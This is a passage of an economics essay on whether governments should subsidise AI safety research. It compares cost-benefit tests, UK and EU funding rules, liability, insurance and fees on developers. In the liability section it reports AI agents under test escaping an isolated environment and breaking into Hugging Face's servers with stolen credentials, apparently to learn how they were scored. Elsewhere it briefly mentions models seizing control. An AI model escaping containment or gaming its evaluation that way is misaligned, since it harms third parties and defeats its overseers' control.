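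A subsidy of £1 costs society £(1 + *L*). It pays for £*a* of added research, which is worth £*ab*. The remaining £(1 − *a*) replaces money the developer would have spent on safety anyway, so the developer can spend that amount on other things or pay it to its owners.

Suppose that £1 is worth as much to the developer as to the taxpayer. The replaced money is then a harmless transfer and counts as a benefit of 1 − *a*. The subsidy passes if

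*ab* + (1 − *a*) > 1 + *L*, which simplifies to *a*(*b* − 1) > *L*.

This can be called the lenient test. Now suppose that gains to the developer's owners count for nothing. The 1 − *a* disappears from the benefits, and the subsidy has to pass a strict test:

*ab* > 1 + *L*

A £10 million subsidy with *a* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.3 has a full cost of £13 million. It adds £5 million of research and leaves the developer £5 million better off. Under the lenient test, the developer's £5 million offsets part of the cost, so the added research has to be worth more than £8 million, or £1.60 for each £1 of added research. Under the strict test, it has to be worth more than £13 million, or £2.60 for each £1. The choice of test matters most when additionality is low, as the next table shows for the same value of *L*.

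| Additionality (*a*) | Lenient test: *b* must exceed | Strict test: *b* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

At full additionality the tests give the same result, because no money is left over for the owners. With matched funding, *a* can exceed 1. If the government puts in £1 on condition that a developer adds £1 that it would not otherwise have spent on safety, the £1 of public money produces £2 of added research. But if the research mostly helps people build more dangerous models, *b* is below 1 and may be negative, and the more research the subsidy adds, the more harm it does.

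### Whether the owners' gains should count

The two tests can produce different results even when everyone agrees on the facts, because they differ on whose gains matter. The lenient test follows the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which £1 counts the same whoever has it. Under that criterion, taking £5 million from taxpayers and giving it to a developer's shareholders does no harm apart from the cost of collecting the tax.

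Many taxpayers would disagree, and some economists have doubts. Rushton cites Tibor Scitovsky's 1941 objection that anyone who uses a rule that ignores who gains and who loses is implicitly accepting the existing distribution of income. A later result from Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz partly supports such a rule. If taxes and benefits already distribute income as well as they practically can, an extra £1 is equally valuable to society whoever receives it. Someone who thinks that shareholders in AI companies pay too little tax should therefore be wary of the lenient test.

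Ignoring the owners completely is rather extreme, since some of them are pension savers. A government could give their gains a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of one half, and *a* and *L* as before, *b* would have to exceed 2.1. The same weight should apply to profits from the research. If a subsidised safety project also makes training cheaper, the developer's saving counts towards *b* in the lenient test but not in the strict one.

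The right test depends on who receives the subsidy. If the government funds a university project that a donor would otherwise have funded, the donor keeps the money and may well give it to other research. Most people would place some value on that, so the lenient test seems reasonable for most university grants. The strict test is easier to justify when the government pays a large developer.

### How British officials apply the test

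British departments proposing significant spending have to follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026). Officials must start with the reason for acting and explain why companies, households and charities can't achieve the goal themselves. Accepted reasons include public goods, external benefits and failures to coordinate. The last would cover developers that would all test their models for longer if each were sure the others would too.

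Officials then describe "business as usual", what will happen if current arrangements continue. Like the hands-off baseline, it includes what companies and charities will do on their own, but it also includes existing public programmes. A proposal for another £10 million of alignment grants therefore has to improve on a world in which AISI already spends £60 million or more a year. If AISI has already funded the best projects, the next £10 million will have a lower *b* than the last. The UK government also warns officials that exaggerating the risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive. This is an easy mistake to make with AI, because there are alarming published forecasts for almost every year of the next decade.

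The Green Book calls results that would have happened anyway "deadweight", as opposed to additionality. It treats subsidies as transfers that in themselves make society neither richer nor poorer, which is the assumption behind the lenient test. Officials can count the transfer as both a cost and a benefit, or leave it out. Suppose half of a £10 million subsidy replaces private money, and the other half funds added research worth £15 million. Leaving out the transfer gives £15 million of benefits for £5 million of costs, a ratio of 3. Including it adds £5 million to each side and cuts the ratio to 2. The net gain is £10 million either way, so the ratios of two projects are comparable only if officials treated transfers the same way in both.

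British officials normally leave out the cost of raising taxes as well, because ministers fix departmental budgets before officials choose individual projects. This makes *L* zero, so any subsidy with *b* above 1 passes the lenient test, however little research it adds. The department still has to think about additionality because it could spend the money on something else. In the example, society gains £10 million if half the subsidy is additional and only £2 million if a tenth is. But *L* is a real cost for a minister deciding whether to raise taxes to pay for safety research.

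Under the UK's rules, officials should generally count only benefits to people who live in the UK. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if a project protected everyone on Earth equally, officials would have to ignore over 99% of its benefits. A project could therefore fail the British test and still be an excellent use of the world's money. The rule also makes the test harder to pass for payments to American developers, because most of the gains to their owners go to people abroad.

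Officials may use a formula in the Green Book to weight gains by income for owners who live in Britain. The formula divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power of 1.3, so an extra £1 for households with twice the median income counts as about 41p. Officials must also show the unweighted figures.

Officials would struggle to put a price on much of what safety research is meant to achieve. The UK government regards effects on national security as generally impossible to express in money, and notes that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare disasters such as pandemics. It suggests calculating the "switching value", or how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even. The thresholds of 1.6 and 2.6 are switching values for *b*. Officials must explain why a £5 million programme could plausibly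 produce £13 million of safety, but they don't have to prove that it will. This requirement is useful because almost any AI project can claim to improve security, and a project whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs can still win approval if its unpriced benefits are large enough.

Some of the other rules would lower the estimate of *b*. Officials have to reduce expected benefits to allow for their own optimism, and they can't normally count jobs, because they have to assume that every new employee leaves a job somewhere else. But one rule favours research whose benefits take a long time to arrive, because officials discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, instead of the 3.5% they use for most benefits in the first 30 years. A life saved in 30 years therefore counts for 64% of its value today, compared with 36% for an ordinary benefit.

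### How the European Union applies it

EU law generally bans state aid, meaning help from a member state that favours particular companies and could distort competition. Research is one of the exceptions. The European Commission lists a framework adopted in October 2022 as its latest rules for research aid. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2022) applies the same framework to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in a decision that reproduces the text.

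Aid has to help develop an economic activity without harming trade more than the common interest allows. Governments can justify it by showing that companies ignore the wider benefits of research, find it too risky, can't raise the money or fail to coordinate. For research projects, the framework treats the spread of knowledge to other companies as the main market failure. The copying gap fits this well, but the protection gap fits less well because the framework is mostly about economic development, although it also recognises wider benefits such as progress towards the EU's climate goals.

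Aid must also have an incentive effect, meaning that it must change what the company does. Lexxion's *Support for Research & Innovation in the Context of the Temporary Framework* describes a scheme that the Commission approved after finding that it would lead to more research. A company normally has to apply before it starts the work, since a project already under way didn't need the aid. The EFTA Surveillance Authority is also doubtful about digital projects that merely replace existing equipment, so a developer would probably have trouble getting aid to replace the worn-out servers on which it tests its models.

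The framework also sets "maximum aid intensities", which cap the share of a project's costs that governments can pay. A cap makes sense if the company will profit from the research even though rivals copy some of it. It is less suitable for the protection gap, because outsiders may receive most of the benefit when a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities.

Much safety funding falls outside EU State aid rules, which don't generally apply to a university's ordinary non-commercial research or to money that EU institutions manage themselves, such as the AI Office's €9 million. Governments can also give many kinds of aid without asking the Commission first, under a regulation that the Commission is revising. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission invites comments on draft new State aid General Block Exemption Regulation* reports that the draft includes updated rules for research. It was still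 a draft in late October 2026, when a group of universities published comments on it in The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026).

The EU rules exist mainly to protect competition, so they can produce a different answer from a British cost-benefit analysis. A government might offer a developer £10 million for safety tests it has already begun. If the money leads to even a few extra tests, and those are worth more than they cost, the subsidy passes the lenient test with *L* at zero. Under the EU rules, the tests already in progress would not qualify for aid, however many people they protected.

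## The case for making developers pay instead

When a government subsidises safety research, taxpayers help pay to reduce a risk that AI developers created. Many people would rather the developers paid. Environmental policy has a similar rule, the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1972. Under this principle, a paint factory that has to keep its waste out of a river buys the filters itself. It will probably raise the price of paint to cover them, so its customers and owners pay rather than taxpayers in general.

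The leading developers could easily afford to pay for safety research. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. But a company may have little reason to do the research even if it has the money. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, when an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, when it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds but makes politics much more polarised, and Mark leaves it running. Customers will pay for direct alignment, but Korinek and Balwit think social alignment generally needs outside intervention. A charge for the harm would give Mark a reason to change the system.

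Coase didn't accept that whoever causes harm should always pay to prevent it. Crop damage depends on both the rancher's cattle and the farmer's field, and the farmer may be able to put up a fence for less than the rancher would lose by keeping fewer cattle. Some AI risks are similar, since a company that might be hacked can make its own servers harder to break into. But people who might catch an engineered disease have few cheap ways to protect themselves, while a developer can decline to release a model that would help someone make it.

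### Charging for harm or paying for safety

Pigou wanted governments to pay for external benefits and to tax activities that harm outsiders. A tax can make a company as careful as a subsidy can. The hypothetical developer in the previous section ran two £100,000 rounds of safety testing without help. It ran a third when the government paid it £40,000 a round, the value of the harm to outsiders that each round prevented. Suppose that an untested model would do £160,000 of expected harm to outsiders, and that the government instead charges the developer for whatever harm remains after testing.

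The third round is worth £80,000 to the developer and now saves it another £40,000 in charges, so it is worth running. The fourth is worth £50,000, or £90,000 with the saving, which is still less than it costs. The developer therefore stops at three rounds, as it did with the subsidy.

| | Subsidy | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of testing | 3 | 3 |
| Expected harm left to outsiders | £40,000 | £40,000 |
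| Government | pays £120,000 | receives £40,000 |
| Net effect on the country | loses £16,000 | gains £32,000 |

The last row again uses an assumed 30p of damage to the economy for each £1 of tax raised. Under either policy, the third round is worth £20,000 more than it costs. Paying for the subsidy does £36,000 of damage, while the money from the charge lets the government cut other taxes and avoid £12,000 of damage.

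The developer is £160,000 better off with the subsidy than with the charge. William Baumol and Wallace Oates explained in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1975) why this affects the number of companies as well as their profits. Take a start-up whose model would lose £50,000 after three rounds of testing. Nobody should build this model, because it loses money and leaves outsiders with £40,000 of expected harm. But the £120,000 subsidy turns the loss into a £70,000 profit, so the start-up goes ahead. With the charge, it would stay out because it would expect to lose £90,000.

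The subsidy can even increase total expected harm. With no policy, each developer runs two rounds and leaves £80,000 of expected harm, so five developers leave £400,000. The subsidy halves the harm from each developer to £40,000, but if it attracts six more developers, the eleven together leave £440,000.

This objection applies mainly to tax credits and other payments to developers. A grant to a university doesn't make building AI models more profitable, unless it replaces research that developers would have paid for. Even a payment to developers is unlikely to create another OpenAI, because training a leading model costs far more than any likely safety subsidy. But such a payment could attract smaller companies that adapt open-weight models.

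### Suing developers after an accident

Officials can't reliably calculate how much harm a new model will do. Under liability they don't have to, because companies pay for harm after it happens. The developer then has to estimate the risk, and it knows more about its model than officials do. A £1 million safety project that cut the chance of a £500 million accident from 1% to 0.5% would save the developer an average of £2.5 million in damages.

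Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than reasonable care. Strict liability works much like the charge in the example. Negligence lets a careful developer ignore the last £40,000 of harm, so it does less to discourage models that aren't worth building. Negligence also requires courts to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months, and publicly funded researchers could help by establishing what a competent safety test looks like. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under both theories in June 2026 and is also seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

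The break-in at Hugging Face has led to more lawsuits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

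California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

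Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because its conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. If the court agrees, a state could act on behalf of people who have not yet been harmed, which isn't possible in an ordinary claim for damages. However, taking away profits may be a weak deterrent. If a developer saves £1 million by skipping a precaution and exposes other people to £50 million of expected harm, a court that takes back the £1 million leaves the developer no worse off than if it had been careful. Ordering the developer to change its practices could achieve more, but the judge would have to choose the precautions, much as a regulator would.

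OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility because the agents acted on their own. If courts accepted that defense, developers would owe less as their agents became more independent, which would reward them for building such agents.

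The threat of lawsuits evidently didn't prevent the break-in. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier, and executives pressed for faster testing. Developers may take the threat more seriously if California wins. Anthropic has already warned investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The unpredictability is itself a problem, because a company that can't tell what courts will punish doesn't know which precautions to pay for.

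### Damage that nobody could pay for

In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company may take too little care if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $20 billion it owns. Its own expected loss is therefore $20 million, and it won't spend more than that to remove the risk.

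In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) found it plausible that many start-ups developing AI couldn't survive a sudden $20 billion bill. Trout's figures were from early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Its value has since risen almost thirtyfold, so it could presumably pay, although its shares would be worth less after a disaster. An epidemic could do far more than $20 billion of damage. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about nine times what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading.

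Trout doubts that a shortage of money is the main problem, and suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In Trout's view, they are racing for a huge market, and a start-up may worry more about falling behind its competitors than about a rare disaster.

After a large enough catastrophe, there would be no court to award damages. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, accepts this but argues that liability could still deter developers. A developer can't know whether a flaw in its system will cause an accident that people survive or one that they don't. If fear of being sued over a survivable accident makes it fix the flaw, an unsurvivable one becomes less likely too. That seems reasonable for agents that escape from tests, since most escapes will do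 limited damage. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, because there may be no smaller accident to sue over.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a modest accident could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk in advance, since there might be nobody left to collect damages after a catastrophe. But the court would have to estimate the damages from a disaster that hadn't happened.

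### Compulsory insurance

A government could make developers insure themselves against large accidents, as it makes drivers insure their cars. If a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would use up $20 billion of cover, a fair premium is about $20 million a year, plus the insurer's costs. Research that halved the risk would save the developer about $10 million a year, giving the developer a reason to do it before anything went wrong. Insurance also guarantees money for victims, but only up to the policy's limit.

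People with insurance may become less careful because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss and charging the risky ones more. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness. Setting the right premium will be especially hard for AI catastrophes, since insurers have no past cases to go by.

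The American nuclear industry is Trout's most detailed precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear companies realised that one operator's mistake could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute to inspect plants and a jointly owned insurer. The insurer covers only members of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but federal regulators helped by keeping the power to revoke licences. Insurance alone hadn't been enough, since the industry already had liability cover when the accident happened.

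Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they owned jointly. Trout would also stop a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict with it. Insurance for ordinary product accidents wouldn't need a mandate, because companies such as Munich Re already sell it.

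A joint insurer would have a reason to fund shared safety research. If a new way of monitoring agents makes accidents rarer at several developers, the insurer pays fewer claims, whichever developer discovered it. Trout expects this to help research on controlling untrustworthy agents and on testing for dangerous abilities. But the paper concludes that public grants "remain essential" to correct the shortage of exploratory research, because it costs a lot at the start and much of the benefit goes to others. Insurers can't be expected to fund a speculative new way of building AI that has no bearing on their customers' existing products. LawZero's system, which has public support, may be an example of such an approach.

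### Fees on risky development

A government could also charge developers for taking a risk, whether or not an accident follows. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works out a fee for deals in which AI companies share data or computing power. Such deals help them build more capable systems sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. In Kapelko's model, the chance that a system is still unsafe after *t* years of safety research is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which researchers learn how to make it safe. If a deal brings the release forward by *s* years, and a disaster would cost *D*, the fee is roughly the added chance of disaster multiplied by its cost:

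fee = *λ*e^(−*λt*) × *s* × *D*

Suppose *D* is $1 trillion, the companies had planned four years of safety research, and the deal saves them six months. The fee is then about $34 billion if *λ* is 0.5 and about $9 billion if *λ* is 1. Nobody has measured *λ* for real safety research, so a government would have little basis for choosing between the two fees.

Kapelko wants the fees to pay for alignment research. An organisation that arranges the deals would collect the fees, and companies would join voluntarily, since there is no world government to compel them. They would pay if arranging a deal themselves would cost more than the fee. But the fee rises with the size of the possible disaster, while the cost of negotiating a deal doesn't, so companies would have the most reason to avoid the fee when the danger was greatest. Kapelko would exclude any company caught avoiding it from later deals,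 which would deter companies only if those deals were worth more than the fees on them. The scheme can also make matters worse if too much of the research makes models more capable, because each deal would then speed up development both directly and through the research it funds.

Officials wouldn't need to estimate *λ* to tax developers' research budgets. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A 1% levy would have raised $50 million from that company alone, more than the Alignment Project's £27 million. Officials could use the money for grants to outside safety researchers without drawing on general taxes.

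### Required spending and the White House Accord

Some researchers have asked for much larger sums. "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's budget that year would have been about $1.7 billion, more than four times Fox's estimate of the world's annual spending on alignment, although the proposal covered a wider range of work.

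No major government required this by law. The same month, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling future superhuman systems. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law require the largest developers to deal with catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither specifies how much they must spend.

A spending rule would be hard to enforce because companies could relabel their ordinary work. Trout points out that safety research is difficult to separate from work on product quality. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts makes it safer but also easier to sell, so its developer would have done the work anyway. The rule would also reward spending even if the research found nothing useful. Its one advantage over a grant is that it would discourage developers from rushing ahead on capabilities, since a minimum of one third would require them to spend £1 on safety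 for every £2 they spent on other research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is about procedures instead of budgets. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four commitments:

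- controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor to check them again
- a committee of independent board members to make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies have until 31 December to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls, and until the end of January to put minimum standards in place. But they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

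The companies pay for all this themselves, but they can stop whenever they like. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The text leaves open making the commitments law later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. A promise, like a subsidy, can therefore lack additionality, although an unnecessary promise wastes much less public money. The auditors may also be lenient with the companies that hire them, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

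An audit can show that a company's controls don't work, but somebody still has to invent better ones. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could at least spread the methods they already have.

### What remains for public money

Liability punishes a company for causing harm but doesn't reward it for knowledge that makes its rivals safer. Suppose a developer could spend $150 million to find a reliable way to detect agents planning an escape. The method would save the developer $100 million in damages and its four rivals a combined $400 million. The developer wouldn't do the research alone, because it would spend more than it saved. The five companies might share the cost, or a joint insurer might pay. If neither happened, a grant could cover the shortfall.

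Liability could make a public grant for safety research more effective, because developers are more likely to use a published safety method if ignoring it could lose them a lawsuit.

Paying a developer to test its own model is much harder to justify, since the government can require the developer to pay for the tests and for an auditor to check them. Requiring tests works even for disasters too large for any company to pay for, since a regulator can act before the model is released. But a government can only require tests that somebody knows how to do. Public money is still useful for inventing new tests, and for exploratory research that neither developers nor their insurers would fund.

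These tools also have to exist before they can replace a subsidy. Demsetz's warning about ideal alternatives applies here too. A grant that looks wasteful beside a well-designed liability law may be better than nothing if the government won't pass the law. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball. The British government would have trouble taxing research that American companies do in California, but it can pay for research at British universities.

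## Private tastes and public safety under a hands-off baseline

Some of what developers sell as safety mainly pleases or protects their own customers, who can pay for it themselves. A government that taxes everyone to fund safety research therefore has to separate that work from work that protects the public. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about a similar problem in the arts, where subsidies support things that some taxpayers love, many ignore and a few find offensive.

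### Why a taxpayer should pay for opera

In 1959 the economist Richard Musgrave proposed a category of "merit wants", which economists now usually call merit goods. People can buy these goods for themselves, but Musgrave thought some deserved a subsidy because people would otherwise choose too little of them for their own good. This argument doesn't depend on benefits to others. Subsidising vaccines to protect the neighbours corrects a market failure, whereas subsidising serious novels because people ought to read better overrules citizens' own choices. Musgrave admitted, in a passage Rushton quotes, that merit goods involve "interference with consumer sovereignty", the principle that people are the best judges of their own interests.

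Musgrave defended the interference by arguing that educated people see the advantages of education more clearly than others do, and that advertising distorts what people buy. In 1972 Tibor Scitovsky made a similar argument for the arts and recommended that Americans listen to more classical music. Rushton reports that economists never really accepted the idea, partly because somebody would have to decide how the public's taste should change.

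The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined an indignant taxpayer who objects to paying for other people's esoteric projects. The taxpayer believes in the benefit principle, which says people should pay for a facility in proportion to what they get out of it. Feinberg answered that some things, such as a difficult mathematical proof, an atonal sonata or an endangered species, have value apart from benefiting anyone, and that this value is reason enough to make people support them. But the taxpayer objected to paying for such things and never denied their value. The philosopher Richard Manning thought it would be better to say outright that the benefit principle is false.

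According to *The moral force of the benefit principle*, many people accept the benefit principle as the fair way to pay for public goods such as security and a clean environment. But the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel call it "inconsistent with every significant theory of social and economic justice". Applied strictly, the principle would make unemployed people pay for unemployment benefit.

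Nagel has also defended public support for things that are good in themselves. In *Equality and Partiality*, he argued that reasonable people can agree that such things exist even if they disagree about what they are, and that this is enough to justify ordinary tax support for identifying and promoting them. Rushton (2026), in *Liberal Arts*, agrees, and complains that American arts policy has drifted because officials are reluctant to make any claim about excellence. Nagel's argument justifies making such claims but gives officials little help in deciding which ones to make. An official with £1 million to spend still has to choose between an opera and a football museum, and agreeing that some things are good in themselves doesn't settle which to fund.

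The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to defend arts funding without ranking opera above football. He compared a culture to a shared language. People who never enter a gallery still use images, stories and ideas that artists introduced, so they benefit when the stock of these is richer. He thought each generation had a duty to leave this cultural structure at least as rich as it found it, and that subsidies should protect the structure without favouring any particular content.

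In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls argued that the state should not use its power to "compel some citizens to pay for unwanted benefits that others desire". He would have let people fund such benefits through an "exchange branch" of government, which could spend money only if citizens agreed, unanimously or nearly so, on what to buy and how much each would pay.

The unlit lane from the discussion of public goods shows how this could work. Carol would vote against a second lamp if it cost her an equal share of £33, because it is worth only £30 to her. If Ann, Bashir and Carol pay £43, £36 and £21 instead, each pays less than the lamp is worth to them, and the lamp goes up. A whole country would have to agree millions of such shares, and everyone would have a reason to say that the lamp was worth nothing to them. *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (Hume, 2024) adds that people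 who opted out of paying would still enjoy any benefit they couldn't be excluded from.

Harry Brighouse's objection starts from neutrality, the principle that the state should not aim to favour some reasonable views of the good life over others. Brighouse wanted the government's neutrality to be plain to reasonable citizens when it spends on things justice doesn't require, with little room for suspicion about its motives. Arts grants do badly by this standard because people associate art with creeds, as in Christian, Muslim and even Communist art, but don't associate motorways with them. Dworkin's defence doesn't remove the suspicion, because nobody can say in advance how a particular grant will enrich the culture, and a citizen can reasonably doubt that it will.

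### A neutral reason to pay

Hume accepts neutrality and still defends much of today's arts funding. Neutrality limits what the state may aim at, so a policy can help some ways of life more than others as long as that isn't its purpose. Funding is neutral if it serves a good that nobody can, in practice, keep from others and that everyone has reason to want as a citizen, whatever their religion or tastes. Clean air meets both conditions, but religious broadcasts in a theocracy fail the second because not everyone has reason to want them, even though anyone can listen.

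Hume argues that arts funding serves "cultural literacy", which helps people in a mixed society understand one another. In Hume's example, Sally lives in a close religious community and believes that homosexuality is a disorder. A new shop where gay and transgender people meet to discuss books baffles her. She never visits galleries, but if her council funds gay artists, she will find her town less bewildering, because she will see their photographs in public buildings and talk to neighbours who have read their novels.

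Jonathan Quong, a defender of neutrality, objected that libraries and galleries can charge for entry, so arts subsidies almost never pay for real public goods. Hume replies that private benefits can lead to public ones. Train passengers pay for their own seats, but everyone breathes cleaner air when passengers leave their cars at home. Hume replies to Brighouse that roads arouse suspicion too. People who live beside a new motorway often notice that it doesn't run past politicians' houses, but governments build motorways anyway.

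Sally might reasonably say that she would rather be left bewildered. Hume concedes that a changing environment can itself be unsettling, and the claim that Sally benefits depends on a view of citizenship she may not share. Hume also requires the spending to achieve its aim effectively compared with the known alternatives, but gives only general reasons for preferring art to, say, language teaching.

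AI safety research is easier to justify to Sally, who doesn't need a theory of citizenship to see why she should want to avoid an engineered disease. The requirement to compare alternatives is harder to satisfy, because a government could often make developers pay instead. Some philosophers, such as Joseph Raz, reject neutrality and would let the state promote valuable things for their own sake. They should have no objection in principle to spending that meets Hume's stricter standard, so that standard is the more useful one to apply to AI.

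### Four properties of an AI system

A company choosing an AI agent might consider whether it has a pleasant tone, protects the company's data, refuses to help attack other people, and stays under human control. Customers' willingness to pay is a good guide to the value of some of these properties but a very bad guide to that of others.

| Property | Who benefits | Who could pay | What customers' demand shows |
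|---|---|---|---|
| A tone the user likes | The user | The user | Roughly what the tone is worth |
| Protection of the customer's own data | Mostly the customer | The customer | What it is worth to customers who can check it |
| Refusal to help attack a third party | Possible victims | A few large companies that might be attacked; otherwise governments | Very little, and it can point the wrong way |
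| Staying under human control | The operator and everyone else | The operator, for its own share | Only the operator's share |

A chatbot's tone is a private taste. If people won't pay an extra £1 a month for a drier sense of humour, it probably isn't worth that much to them. A developer can also reserve it for subscribers, so a subsidy would fail Hume's test. Supporters of the subsidy would have to rely on Musgrave instead and argue that people ought to value dry humour more than they do.

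Data protection is mostly a private benefit too, but customers find it harder to judge. A bank can have its own staff inspect a developer's security before it signs a contract, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can't tell how well the developer protects the conversation, and may choose a careless developer. Low demand for data protection may therefore mean only that customers can't judge it. Independent inspections or a reliable label would address this more directly than a research grant. A customer's data can also include other people's private information. If a hospital's AI agent leaks medical records, the patients suffer most, although the hospital chose the agent.

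Refusing to help a customer with an attack benefits the potential victims. Suppose a developer's safeguards against hacking prevent £10 million of damage a year to outsiders, but sometimes block harmless requests, which costs each of its million customers the equivalent of £2 a year in annoyance. Removing the safeguards would make customers £2 million a year better off and society as a whole £8 million a year worse off, and a rival could win business by doing so. Customers who want to hack somebody would pay extra for a model without safeguards, and the sales figures would not distinguish their spending from anyone else's.

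For an agent to stay under human control, people must at least be able to stop it and correct it. Operators want this for their own sake, but their demand doesn't reflect the benefit to others. Imagine a company whose agent manages its servers, with a 1% chance each year of getting out of control and doing £5 million of damage to the company and £20 million to others who can't recover their losses. A reliable way to stop the agent costs £100,000 a year. It saves the company an average of £50,000 a year and everyone else £200,000. The company won't buy it, because its own savings are only a fifth of the total, even though the total is two and a half times the cost. The break-in at Hugging Face was similar. OpenAI had reason to keep control of its agents, but another company owned the servers they entered.

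Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct alignment (with the operator's goals) and social alignment (with the interests of everyone affected) helps explain these differences. A pleasant tone and data protection are mostly parts of direct alignment, so operators will pay for them. Refusing to help with an attack improves social alignment but reduces direct alignment, because the operator doesn't get what they asked for. Human control usually serves both, but an agent that obeys a criminal perfectly is under human control without being socially aligned.

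Operators also notice failures of direct alignment quickly. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, and it wakes his boss. Nobody needs to subsidise research into preventing this. In a second version of the story about Mark, whose recommendation system polarises politics, the polarisation dismays him. The system and the harm are the same as before, but this now counts as a failure of direct alignment, and Mark has a reason to pay for a solution. Whether the market will deal with a harm to outsiders therefore depends on how much the operator minds it as well as on its size.

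Refusal and human control both serve aims that Hume would call neutral. A developer can't protect its subscribers from an epidemic without also protecting their neighbours, and people of every religion have reason to want that protection. Research on these properties can qualify even if some of the benefit is private, as it is for the train passengers. For example, a company could sell a tool that detects when agents are planning to escape, and the lower risk would also benefit people who had never heard of the company.

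### What low demand can show

Empty seats at an orchestra's concert are evidence that people would rather spend the evening elsewhere. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some people can't afford a ticket and others might have learned to enjoy the music. Rushton grew up knowing little about visual art but came to enjoy it as an adult by reading about it and visiting galleries. But people can do this without a subsidy, and it is hard to show that a government knows which tastes they would be glad to have acquired.

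Low demand for a public safety property isn't even weak evidence that the property has low value. In the example of the agent that manages servers, the company would pay up to £50,000 for control whether the possible damage to others was £20 million or £20 billion. The amount it would pay therefore can't measure the danger to the public.

Low demand isn't evidence of high value either. Valuable research on preventing epidemics may have no buyers, but neither does useless research, so a supporter of subsidies has to estimate the benefit some other way.

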